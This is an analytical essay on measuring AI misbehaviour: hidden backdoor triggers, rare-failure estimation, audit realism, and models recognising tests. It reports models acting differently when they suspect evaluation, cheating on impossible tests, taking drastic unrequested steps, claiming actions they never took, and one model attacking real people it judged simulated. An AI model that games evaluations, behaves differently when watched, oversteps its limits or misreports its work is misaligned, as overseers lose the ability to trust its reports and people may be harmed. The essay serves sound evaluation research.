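For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test in 100,000 and in 10 per cent of deployment inputs. A safe model never causes harm, and an unsafe one causes harm exactly when the trigger appears, so L is 1. After 1,000 tests, there is a 99 per cent chance that the trigger hasn't appeared and the two models have behaved identically. The true harm rate is either 0 or 10 per cent, so an evaluator who reports 5 per cent is wrong by 5 percentage points either way. The theorem's constant is conservative, so it guarantees an error of at least 2.5 points rather than the full 5. After 300,000 tests, this lower bound falls to about 0.1 points, because the trigger has probably appeared.

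The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only outputs, has no deployment samples, and gets no hint of the trigger from the model's behaviour on other inputs. The second assumption matters most, because an evaluator who could run the unsafe model on 100 deployment inputs would see about ten failures. Replaying real traffic therefore avoids the problem if past traffic contains the trigger and the trigger survives the replay. It doesn't help with triggers that appear only later.

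The limit remains even if the evaluator chooses each input based on earlier answers. Srivastava constructs triggers scattered so that every new input has the same chance t of containing one. The guaranteed error is then (tL/4)(1 − mt), which is only about 2.5 in a million in the example, because these triggers are as rare in deployment as in tests. To make a trigger impossible to find in tests but common in deployment, Srivastava has to assume that the deployment environment contains a cryptographic secret the evaluator lacks. These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

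### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Ordinary rare failures usually have more detectable patterns. They may cluster in certain kinds of input, or a model may have a small probability of giving a harmful answer to each of many requests. Several methods use these patterns to reduce the number of samples needed.

Stratified sampling divides inputs into groups and tests the risky groups more heavily. If only one conversation in 1,000 could lead to a certain harm, we can show that the overall harm rate is below one in a million by showing that the rate within that group is below one in 1,000. That takes about 3,000 clean samples from the group, instead of 3 million from all traffic. The smaller sample is enough only if we know that the harm can't happen outside the group.

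Importance sampling draws risky cases more often and gives each one less weight, so the average still refers to the original distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses a small number of trials to find which inputs tend to cause failures, then concentrates on those. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines importance sampling with stratified random sampling for classifiers already in use, and proves that under mild conditions the combination has a lower average squared error than either method alone. With either method, a tester who overlooks a group of failures may draw no samples from it and get an estimate that is too low.

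*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to the answers a model gives to one fixed request. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from this unsafe version, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If a harmful answer has probability 0.0001 under the original and 0.5 under the unsafe version, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.0002, and about 250 occurrences in 500 samples give the correct estimate of 0.0001. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answers.

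Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent after 10,000 samples per request. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from repeated sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals and an unsafe version of the model that produces the same kinds of harm as the original. They also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about deployment.

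### Extrapolating from the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures too rare to appear in testing (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). They measure how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. For a query with probability p, the score is −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

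Suppose the riskiest query in a typical 100 has a probability p of one in a million of producing the harm, and the riskiest in a typical 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will produce the harm about 1.7 per cent of the time. A developer could make this forecast from a test in which the model probably never produced the harm.

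When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings for this forecast, they underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look next but too coarse to confirm a tolerance. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

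*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs, using only the model's answers. The researchers send random prompts, keep those that produced the most severe behaviour, search for variations that produce behaviour at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, six stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in a million. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution of random token sequences, and the paper warns against reading the results as rates in deployment.

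Both methods need near misses to predict more extreme cases. A query that produces harm one time in a million helps predict one that does so one time in a hundred, and a long answer helps predict a longer one. Srivastava's unsafe model produces no near misses, because without the trigger it behaves exactly like the safe model.

### Looking inside the model

An evaluator who suspects a trigger of that kind can instead inspect the model's internal activations. Srivastava analyses a probe, a detector that reads the model's internals and guesses whether the trigger is active. Its quality γ is the share of triggered inputs it recognises plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. To estimate deployment harm to within r, with a chance of error of at most η, Srivastava's bound calls for

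$$m=\frac{18}{\gamma^2r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from deployment and as many from tests. For a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input, an r of 0.01 and an η of 5 per cent, that is about 1.5 million of each.

The real requirement may be higher, because the proof assumes that every test input is informative about how harmful the triggered behaviour is, but few test inputs contain the trigger. The evaluator also has to build the probe without knowing the trigger. An evaluator who can grade the model's behaviour on deployment inputs can estimate the harm rate directly from about 18,000 of them, by Hoeffding's inequality. The probe is more useful when nobody can grade the outcome in time, for instance when a fault planted in a program would cause damage only months later.

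## How well do current realism tests for language models measure indistinguishability?

Language models increasingly write the test conversations for other language models. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, a person writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether the target (the model under test) will cheat on a coding task it can't complete honestly. A second model, the auditor, turns the instruction into a scenario by writing the target's standing instructions, playing the user, and making up a plausible result each time the target opens a file or runs a program. A third model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour. The audit transcripts make up Q.

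Simulating a whole computer without mistakes is hard. A file may change between two readings, or a project may be suspiciously tidy. A capable target model can notice such flaws and conclude that it is being tested, and may then act differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that the resulting estimates can be too high or too low, because the model may adapt to what it thinks the evaluator wants.

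The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested, but this misses many cases in which the model recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Another method is to show a model the finished transcript and ask how realistic it looks. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real programming sessions as tests, so a low realism rating is hard to interpret.

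They prefer the realism win rate. A language-model judge sees one audit transcript and one real transcript and picks the more realistic one. The win rate, w, is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. It is 50 per cent if the judge can only guess, and zero if the judge always recognises the audit.

### From win rate to advantage

A win rate is measured on pairs of transcripts, while a tolerance usually concerns single transcripts. To convert one into the other, suppose the judge gives every transcript a realism score and always picks the one with the higher score. As before, varying the cut-off traces a detection curve. Its AUROC is 1 − w, so the area above the curve is w. The largest advantage of any cut-off, a, is the curve's greatest height above the diagonal.

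No point on the curve is more than a above the diagonal. The region out of the curve's reach, in the top left corner, is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − a, so w is at least (1 − a)²/2. For the other limit, suppose also that the curve is concave, meaning that a higher score always implies better odds that the transcript is real. The curve then lies on or above the two straight lines that join its highest point to the ends of the diagonal. These lines enclose an area of a/2 above the diagonal, so 1 − w is at least ½ + a/2. Together, for w below one half,

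$$1-\sqrt{2w}\ \le\ a\ \le\ 1-2w$$

For a win rate of 32.8 per cent, the advantage is between 0.19 and 0.34.

Two hypothetical judges show that both ends are possible. The first recognises a mark that appears in 34.4 per cent of real transcripts and in no audits, and guesses when the mark is absent. It guesses in 65.6 per cent of pairs and gets half of those wrong, so the win rate is 32.8 per cent and the judge's advantage is 0.344. The second is certain about 19 per cent of real transcripts and 19 per cent of audits, and guesses only when it is certain about neither transcript in a pair. That happens in 0.81 × 0.81, or 65.6 per cent, of pairs, so the win rate is again 32.8 per cent, but this judge's advantage is only 0.19.

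The lower limit is more dependable. If the order within each pair is random, the total variation distance is at least 1 − √(2w) for any judge, consistent or not, because no method of judging pairs can beat the best possible AUROC. The upper limit needs both assumptions, and without concavity it rises to 1 − w, or 0.67 in the example.

Concavity can easily fail. For example, a judge might rate half of all real conversations as more realistic than any audit, and the other half, which are about crimes, as less realistic than any audit. The win rate would be 50 per cent, the same as for perfectly realistic audits. Yet all the audits would score between the two groups of real conversations, so a rule that labels every transcript with a middling score an audit would separate the two sources without error.

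### Borrowing from real deployments

Kissane and colleagues thought auditors gave themselves away partly because they had to write everything from scratch, so they gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In five scenarios, the target had to fix a bug, but one of the tests for the fix was impossible to pass and the user had forbidden changing the tests. Across 50 audits, the average win rate rose from 4.6 per cent to 32.8 per cent, with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

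That is a large improvement, but it was measured against only 25 real transcripts, all from sessions in which Kissane had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Even if we treat these as independent samples of real use, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 27 points either side of the win rate. Guaranteeing a margin of 5 points would take 738 sessions. And because all 25 came from one person, they are weak evidence of how other programmers work.

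In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one at a natural point, and let the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, so the auditor did not have to invent a project. A judge then compared the results with 30 other real sessions. The continuations had a win rate of 0.42, and the original sessions they came from had 0.43. Audits written from scratch had 0.29, which shows that the judge could recognise at least some artificial sessions.

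We can convert this result into an advantage without assuming anything about scores or curves. The discriminator takes a single session, pairs it with a random one from the 30, and outputs 1 if the judge finds the first more realistic. The rate at which it outputs 1 is the win rate, so its advantage between continuations and original sessions is the difference between their win rates. That difference was 0.012, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.040 in favour of the originals to 0.015 in favour of the continuations. This would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 fixed beforehand, but not one with a margin of 0.03.

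The win rate of 0.42 should be compared with the win rate for original sessions rather than with 0.50, because the original sessions also fell short of 0.50, by nearly as much.

Still, the 90 audits in this comparison came from only ten sessions, and 92 per cent of the variation in their win rates was between sessions. The judge also read the real opening along with the invented ending, so a clumsy ending may have been hard to notice. The auditor and the judge were both DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a model may overlook oddities typical of its own writing. Lim and Neo used three other models as targets, none of which had written the openings, so a target might notice that the earlier replies weren't its own. They also found that a realistic audit doesn't always test the target. In one scenario, a colleague's login details were supposed to tempt the target, but in several runs the target never came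 across them.

### Which real transcripts?

The win rate also depends on which real transcripts the audits are compared with. If the comparison set contains only routine programming, a judge can do well by picking the more dramatic transcript as the audit. Kissane and colleagues therefore made a second set of 30 transcripts, with ten programming sessions, ten real chats that involved misuse or harmful requests, and ten chats with users in an unusual or vulnerable situation.

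They used it for a scenario in which the target learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. With the real resources alone, the win rate was close to zero. A more detailed instruction raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the resources to that version raised it only to 19.3 per cent, so the shutdown scenario itself gave the audit away more than the details around it did.

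When Sonnet 4.5, the judge, compared the real transcripts with one another, it consistently found the harmful chats the least realistic. Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Sonnet 4.5's realism judgments therefore partly reflect how alarming a transcript is, and an evaluator can get a high win rate from it by making the audits less alarming.

The audits that people care about most often stage situations that are rare in deployment, such as a request for help with a crime or an attempt to shut down a model in the middle of a task. Such an audit should resemble real cases of the same kind, but for some kinds there may be no real cases to compare it with. Lim and Neo dealt with a mild version of this problem by including ten sessions in which a coding agent had really misbehaved, so that misbehaviour alone would not mark a transcript as an audit.

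### Refining a test against its own target

The next step is to ask the target what looks wrong. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, add a loop to every turn of the audit:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user's message or the result of a command.
2. A copy of the target criticises the draft and suggests how to make it look more like deployment.
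3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like deployment.

In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of this, and the four winners went into a knockout tournament. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6 throughout. Over 149 scenarios, the win rate rose from 10 to 26 per cent when Sonnet 4.6 was also the target, from 2 to 7 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 as the target, from 1 to 6 per cent with GPT-5.5, and from 14 to 23 per cent with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

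Part of the gain might have come from using more computation, so Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount on longer audits with many branches and kept the most realistic branch. This gave a win rate of 18 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28 per cent for the loop on the same scenarios. A second technique puts the target inside a real programming tool, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those of deployment. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9 to 21 per cent. Combining it with the loop did better than either alone for every target.

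The target model guides the refinement, picks the winning draft, and then judges whether the finished audit looks real. A good argument for this is that the target is the discriminator the audit has to fool, so another model's classification seems irrelevant.

However, the target's answer when asked is only one of the functions it can compute. The loop removes the clues that the target reports as a critic, and the same model then judges the results to produce the win rate. If a clue affects the target's behaviour but the target doesn't report it, the loop doesn't remove it and the judge doesn't detect it. The win rate can therefore rise more than realism does.

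Suppose the model's realism score for a draft is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one reflecting real resemblance to deployment and the other the model's own quirks. The best of four drafts then scores on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, but only half of that gain is real resemblance. The other half disappears if a judge with different quirks scores the same draft. Nobody knows the true proportion for these models, and the loop selects a draft this way many times in each audit.

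Two other judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how openly the targets voiced suspicion. The scores fell for all four targets, though less clearly for GPT-5.5, which voiced very little to begin with. This evidence is encouraging but not independent, because removing the clues that a model would mention also leaves it with less to mention. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured the branch they chose as most realistic against real transcripts that had played no part in the choice, which guards against overfitting to the transcripts but not to the judge. Guarding against the latter requires a final measurement by a judge that took no part in the refinement, preferably a stronger one, or by a classifier trained on real and refined transcripts.

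The choice of critic also affects how closely audits follow their instructions. As the audits became more realistic, they strayed further from their instructions, fastest with GPT-5.5. When Ahlqvist and colleagues replaced one role at a time with Opus 4.8, only changing the critic fixed this. GPT-5.5 had taken the audit's purpose into account in about 9 per cent of its critiques, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. A critic that judges only realism will push an audit away from its purpose, because dropping the test is an easy way to make the audit look real. The gains in realism persisted in scenarios where the audit followed its instructions.

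### Pairs and single transcripts

The conversion assumes a judge with one consistent score. In experiments from the spring of 2026, Menon found that real judges don't behave this way. Menon used ten audits, five about resisting shutdown and five about tampering with monitoring, and ten real technical chats, and presented each pair in both orders.

Judges favoured whichever transcript came second. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, moving the audit from first to second place raised the audit's win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.5, the increase was 7 to 9 points. In one pair, Sonnet 4.5 described the same transcript as a carefully built evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

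Menon recommends showing each pair in both orders, which is necessary but doesn't fully remove the position effect. Suppose that a judge picks the second transcript regardless of its contents in 40 per cent of pairs, and in the rest recognises the audit and picks the other transcript. The audit then wins 40 per cent of the time when shown second and never when shown first. Its average win rate is 20 per cent, although the judge never preferred an audit for its contents. If Menon's judges worked this way, the position effect would account for 15 to 21 percentage points of Sonnet 4.5's balanced win rate, and for at least half of Opus 4.5's.

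Menon's other result is worse for the metric, because the win rate changed with the judge and the rating method. With the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 gave the audits win rates of 28 to 45 per cent, and Opus 4.5 gave them 4.4 to 7 per cent. When each judge rated the same transcripts one at a time, from 0 to 10, no audit got a higher average rating than any real chat, which implies a win rate of zero.

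A win rate of 45 per cent converts to an advantage of at most 0.10. But unless some ratings were tied, a cut-off between the two groups' ratings would have had an advantage of 1 on these transcripts. So the same judge's answers could support a claim of near-indistinguishability or complete separation, depending only on how the tester asked.

Menon leaves open which answer an evaluator should use. To assess the risk that the target will recognise a test, I would give more weight to single ratings, because a deployed model sees one conversation and has nothing to compare it with.

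The single ratings came from a small sample in which the real chats were shorter than the audits, so the judges may have used length as a clue. In both methods, the judge also has instructions to look for artificial transcripts, which a deployed model does not have.

Menon repeated part of the experiment with audits made by Kissane and colleagues' method. Sonnet 4.5 again favoured the second transcript. In a pilot of 50 comparisons, Opus 4.5 as the judge never favoured the audit, even when it was the second transcript. Kissane and colleagues had likewise found that judges differed greatly in how well they recognised audits, while the choice of target model made little difference.

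### A more realistic test is also a different test

If awareness of being tested were distorting the results, we might expect behaviour to change as audits became more realistic. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated at the impossible coding tasks. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but with wide error bars. Sonnet 4.5 may not act on its suspicions, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest another possibility, that a model changes its behaviour only when it is at least 99 per cent sure it is being tested.

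Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, got a different result from a similar experiment. They gave auditors a real codebase and scored cheating from 1 to 10. In two of the four combinations of auditor and target, the average score dropped, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the other, and realism ratings rose. The other two combinations had almost no cheating with or without the codebase.

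Slater and colleagues point out that a fixed codebase may also limit what the auditor can invent, and an auditor with less freedom may build a weaker temptation, so we can't conclude that the targets behaved better because they believed the scenario. The study's three judges hardly agreed on how realistic each scenario was, though most ratings fell in a narrow band, which makes agreement hard to detect.

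Ahlqvist and colleagues could see more of what had changed between the original and refined audits. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. For every target, the refined audits were longer, more gradual and less blatant. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, after finding documented wrongdoing and no human to turn to. The refined audits didn't put it in that position. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the harm was stated openly, but it went along with harm hidden in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed, and long tasks gave it more opportunities to do so.

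These are useful findings about the models, but they are ambiguous measurements of evaluation awareness because the refinement changed both the situation and how credible it was. Separating the two effects would require pairs of audits with the same temptation, pressure and length that differ only in the clues that the model is being tested.

### How often models suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

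That figure covers only tests, and the advantage is the difference between the rate of suspicion in tests and the rate in real tasks. The second rate matters because a model that always suspects a test can't use the suspicion to behave differently in deployment. If the rate in real tasks were 90 per cent, the advantage would be only 0.06, whereas if it were 5 per cent, the advantage would be 0.91.

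Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 has the same gap. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal state looked for signs that it treated an audit as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that they found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models, and objects that Anthropic says little about which way the choices shifted or by how much.

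A study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared six models in a safety test with the same models in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones. Whichever test and real rates belong to the same model, the difference between them, which is the advantage, is between 0.33 and 0.79. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, so some of this advantage may reflect differences between the tasks.

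A model's false suspicion that a real situation is a test is itself dangerous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test at AISI, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Its stated belief about whether a situation is real therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do.

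### The epsilon and the class behind each result

The table converts the win rates into advantages. The ranges in all but the last three rows assume a judge with a consistent score and a concave curve, an assumption that Menon's results make doubtful.

| Transcripts | Win rate | Advantage | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri audits, coding (Kissane and colleagues) | 4.6% | 0.70–0.91 | Sonnet 4.5, with 25 sessions by one programmer |
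| The same with real resources | 32.8% | 0.19–0.34 | The same |
| Shutdown scenario, rewritten, with resources | 19.3% | 0.38–0.61 | Sonnet 4.5, with 30 mixed transcripts |
| Refined audits (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | 26% | 0.28–0.48 | Sonnet 4.6, which guided the refinement |
| The same | 23% | 0.32–0.54 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, likewise |
| The same | 7% | 0.63–0.86 | Opus 4.8, likewise |
| The same | 6% | 0.65–0.88 | GPT-5.5, likewise |
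| Shutdown and monitoring audits (Menon) | 0%, implied by single ratings | 1, barring ties | Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, rating one transcript at a time |
| Continuations (Lim and Neo) | 42%, against 43% for their sources | 0.01, and probably no more than 0.04 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 30 coding sessions |
| OpenAI's safety test (Infobae) | – | 0.33–0.79 | The model's own mention of being evaluated |

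In every row the class contains a single discriminator, so the results are much better at ruling out a tolerance than at establishing one. The refined audits fail a tolerance of 0.10 against Opus 4.8, and would still fail with more judges in the class. Under the conversion, an evaluator would need a win rate of at least 45 per cent to show that a judge's advantage is at most 0.10. Among the audits written from scratch, only some of Menon's reached that rate, and the same judge could tell those from real samples when it saw them one at a time.

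Of the transcripts discussed here, only the continuations have a small measured epsilon. That epsilon applies to one modest judge and to endings of up to three exchanges in ordinary coding sessions. With little extra work, a tester could strengthen the claim by giving the same transcripts to several stronger judges, individually and in pairs, and reporting the largest advantage that holds up on new sessions.

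Even with a win rate of 49.5 per cent, a model could recognise 1 per cent of deployment inputs with certainty, and 25 or 30 real transcripts would probably include none of those inputs. OpenAI also observes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

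## Do samples that pass a discriminator also predict how often a system misbehaves?

A developer can check whether a judge recognises test transcripts. They can also use the transcripts to forecast how often a model will misbehave, then compare the forecast with what happens after release. The two checks can disagree because a judge can use anything in a transcript, while the forecast depends on a few rare events.

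### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested such forecasts on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, starts with recent conversations between users and the current model. They pick user messages at random, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model labels the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of flagged replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies. Here P is the new model's real conversations, and Q is the shortened earlier conversations with the new model's replies added.

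The study used about 1.3 million conversations with deployed GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 behaviours, including hateful content and lying about the results of a web search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the release, improved their software afterwards, and registered new forecasts a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

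A forecast can match the later measurement and still be wrong about the true rate, because both depend on the same grader. If the grader misses half of all lies each time, the forecast may match the measurement exactly even though the model lies twice as often as measured.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the behaviours that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92 per cent), and the existing test did so in seven (54 per cent).

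Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the test's prompts on that subject, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the existing test scores seven out of ten against nine out of ten, a much smaller gap. But these cases also show a weakness of a fixed set of prompts, which can't distinguish between models once they all pass.

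Over all 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some of the behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate strongly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have given 0.87.

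The size of the errors is more informative. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The table shows some of those for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times |
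| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |

The first row is a clear success, since the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. The worst failure is calculator hacking, in the last row, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was far below GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate tripled. At a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 replies should contain about 35 cases, so chance can't explain a forecast of 1.7.

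Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Underestimates are worse than overestimates for a safety claim, because a developer who relied on these forecasts would have expected less misbehaviour than users encountered.

Williams and colleagues also predicted, as their main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption that rates stay the same between models. The data did not support this. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 behaviours but not on average. On the registered score, its much worse result on fabricated facts was nearly offset by its better result on lying about tools, and most of the remaining shortfall came from calculator hacking. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the cases where forecasts matter most.

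The data also supported a second hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates better than the existing test (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the existing test's estimates after seeing the outcomes.

No forecast of this kind can be exact, because the rates change over time. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

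### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulated model runs under different conditions from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by having GPT-5.4 also replay conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves when it continues conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it continues conversations from its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

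$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

In the first factor, only the conversation beginnings differ. The second factor keeps the model and the source of the beginnings the same, so it measures the effect of the environment (the software and tools around the model).

The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the sampling software and the production software, which they have since fixed.

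The two factors can also cancel. If the old conversations double the rate of some behaviour and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right even though the simulation is wrong in two ways. An accurate forecast is therefore weaker evidence of fidelity than an accurate replay of a model on its own traffic.

A developer can run that replay before the next release, using the model already deployed. For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was again a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be noise. The system card also says that nobody could fairly validate the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation software had changed too much. Registering a forecast in advance helps only if the developer can still make the same measurement when the outcomes arrive.

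### What the discriminators found

Williams and colleagues also measured how well models could recognise the simulation by showing GPT-5.2 whole transcripts and asking whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ones, an advantage of about 0.94. The evaluations were recognisable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly homework or users trying out the model.

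For simulated conversations the figure was 5.1 per cent, an advantage of about 0.003. This is a very good result, but it was easy to get because everything in a simulated conversation except the last reply is real.

Programming agents are harder to simulate because one task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the result of each command. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's programming agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 received the beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one.

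At first the judge picked the simulated ending in only 11.6 per cent of pairs. Williams and colleagues then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. With all of these, the judge picked the simulated ending in 49.5 per cent of pairs.

However, GPT-5.4 produced the real ending in each pair and GPT-5.5 produced the simulated one. OpenAI found in the same simulations that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. So the judge was close to guessing even though the two sets of endings differed in how often the model misbehaved, which is what a forecast has to predict.

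### What near-parity permits

By the conversion used for realism win rates, 49.5 per cent corresponds to an advantage of between 0.005 and 0.01 for a judge with consistent scores. Take the lower figure, and assume generously that it holds for every discriminator in a class that includes the relevant harm test. If a behaviour occurs in 2 of every 100,000 simulated sessions, the transfer inequality limits its real rate to

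$$0.00002+0.005=0.00502$$

or 502 per 100,000, which is 251 times the simulated rate. To rule out even a doubling, epsilon would have to be 0.00002.

A tolerance of 0.005 is easy to meet, as the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, but the absolute difference was 33.5 per 100,000, so a discriminator that detects calculator hacking has an advantage of only 0.0003. The largest absolute error, on fabricated facts, gives a discriminator an advantage of 0.002, so all 20 forecasts meet the tolerance. A forecast of zero for every misbehaviour would also meet it, because the most common misbehaviour had a rate of 0.0032.

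A more useful test would compare only the conversations in which the behaviour can occur. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations could lead the model to use its browser as a calculator, and that all the calculator hacking happens in them. The model then hacks in 35.2 per cent of those conversations in real use and 1.7 per cent in the simulation. On these conversations the same discriminator has an advantage of 0.34, which a few dozen conversations from each source would be enough to detect.

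### What would connect the two measurements

The 49.5 per cent win rate on the realism test comes from programming sessions inside OpenAI. The 21-fold error in the estimated rate of calculator hacking comes from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which Williams and colleagues simulated with different software. The two results therefore don't show that one simulation passed the test and then made the error, and neither explains the other.

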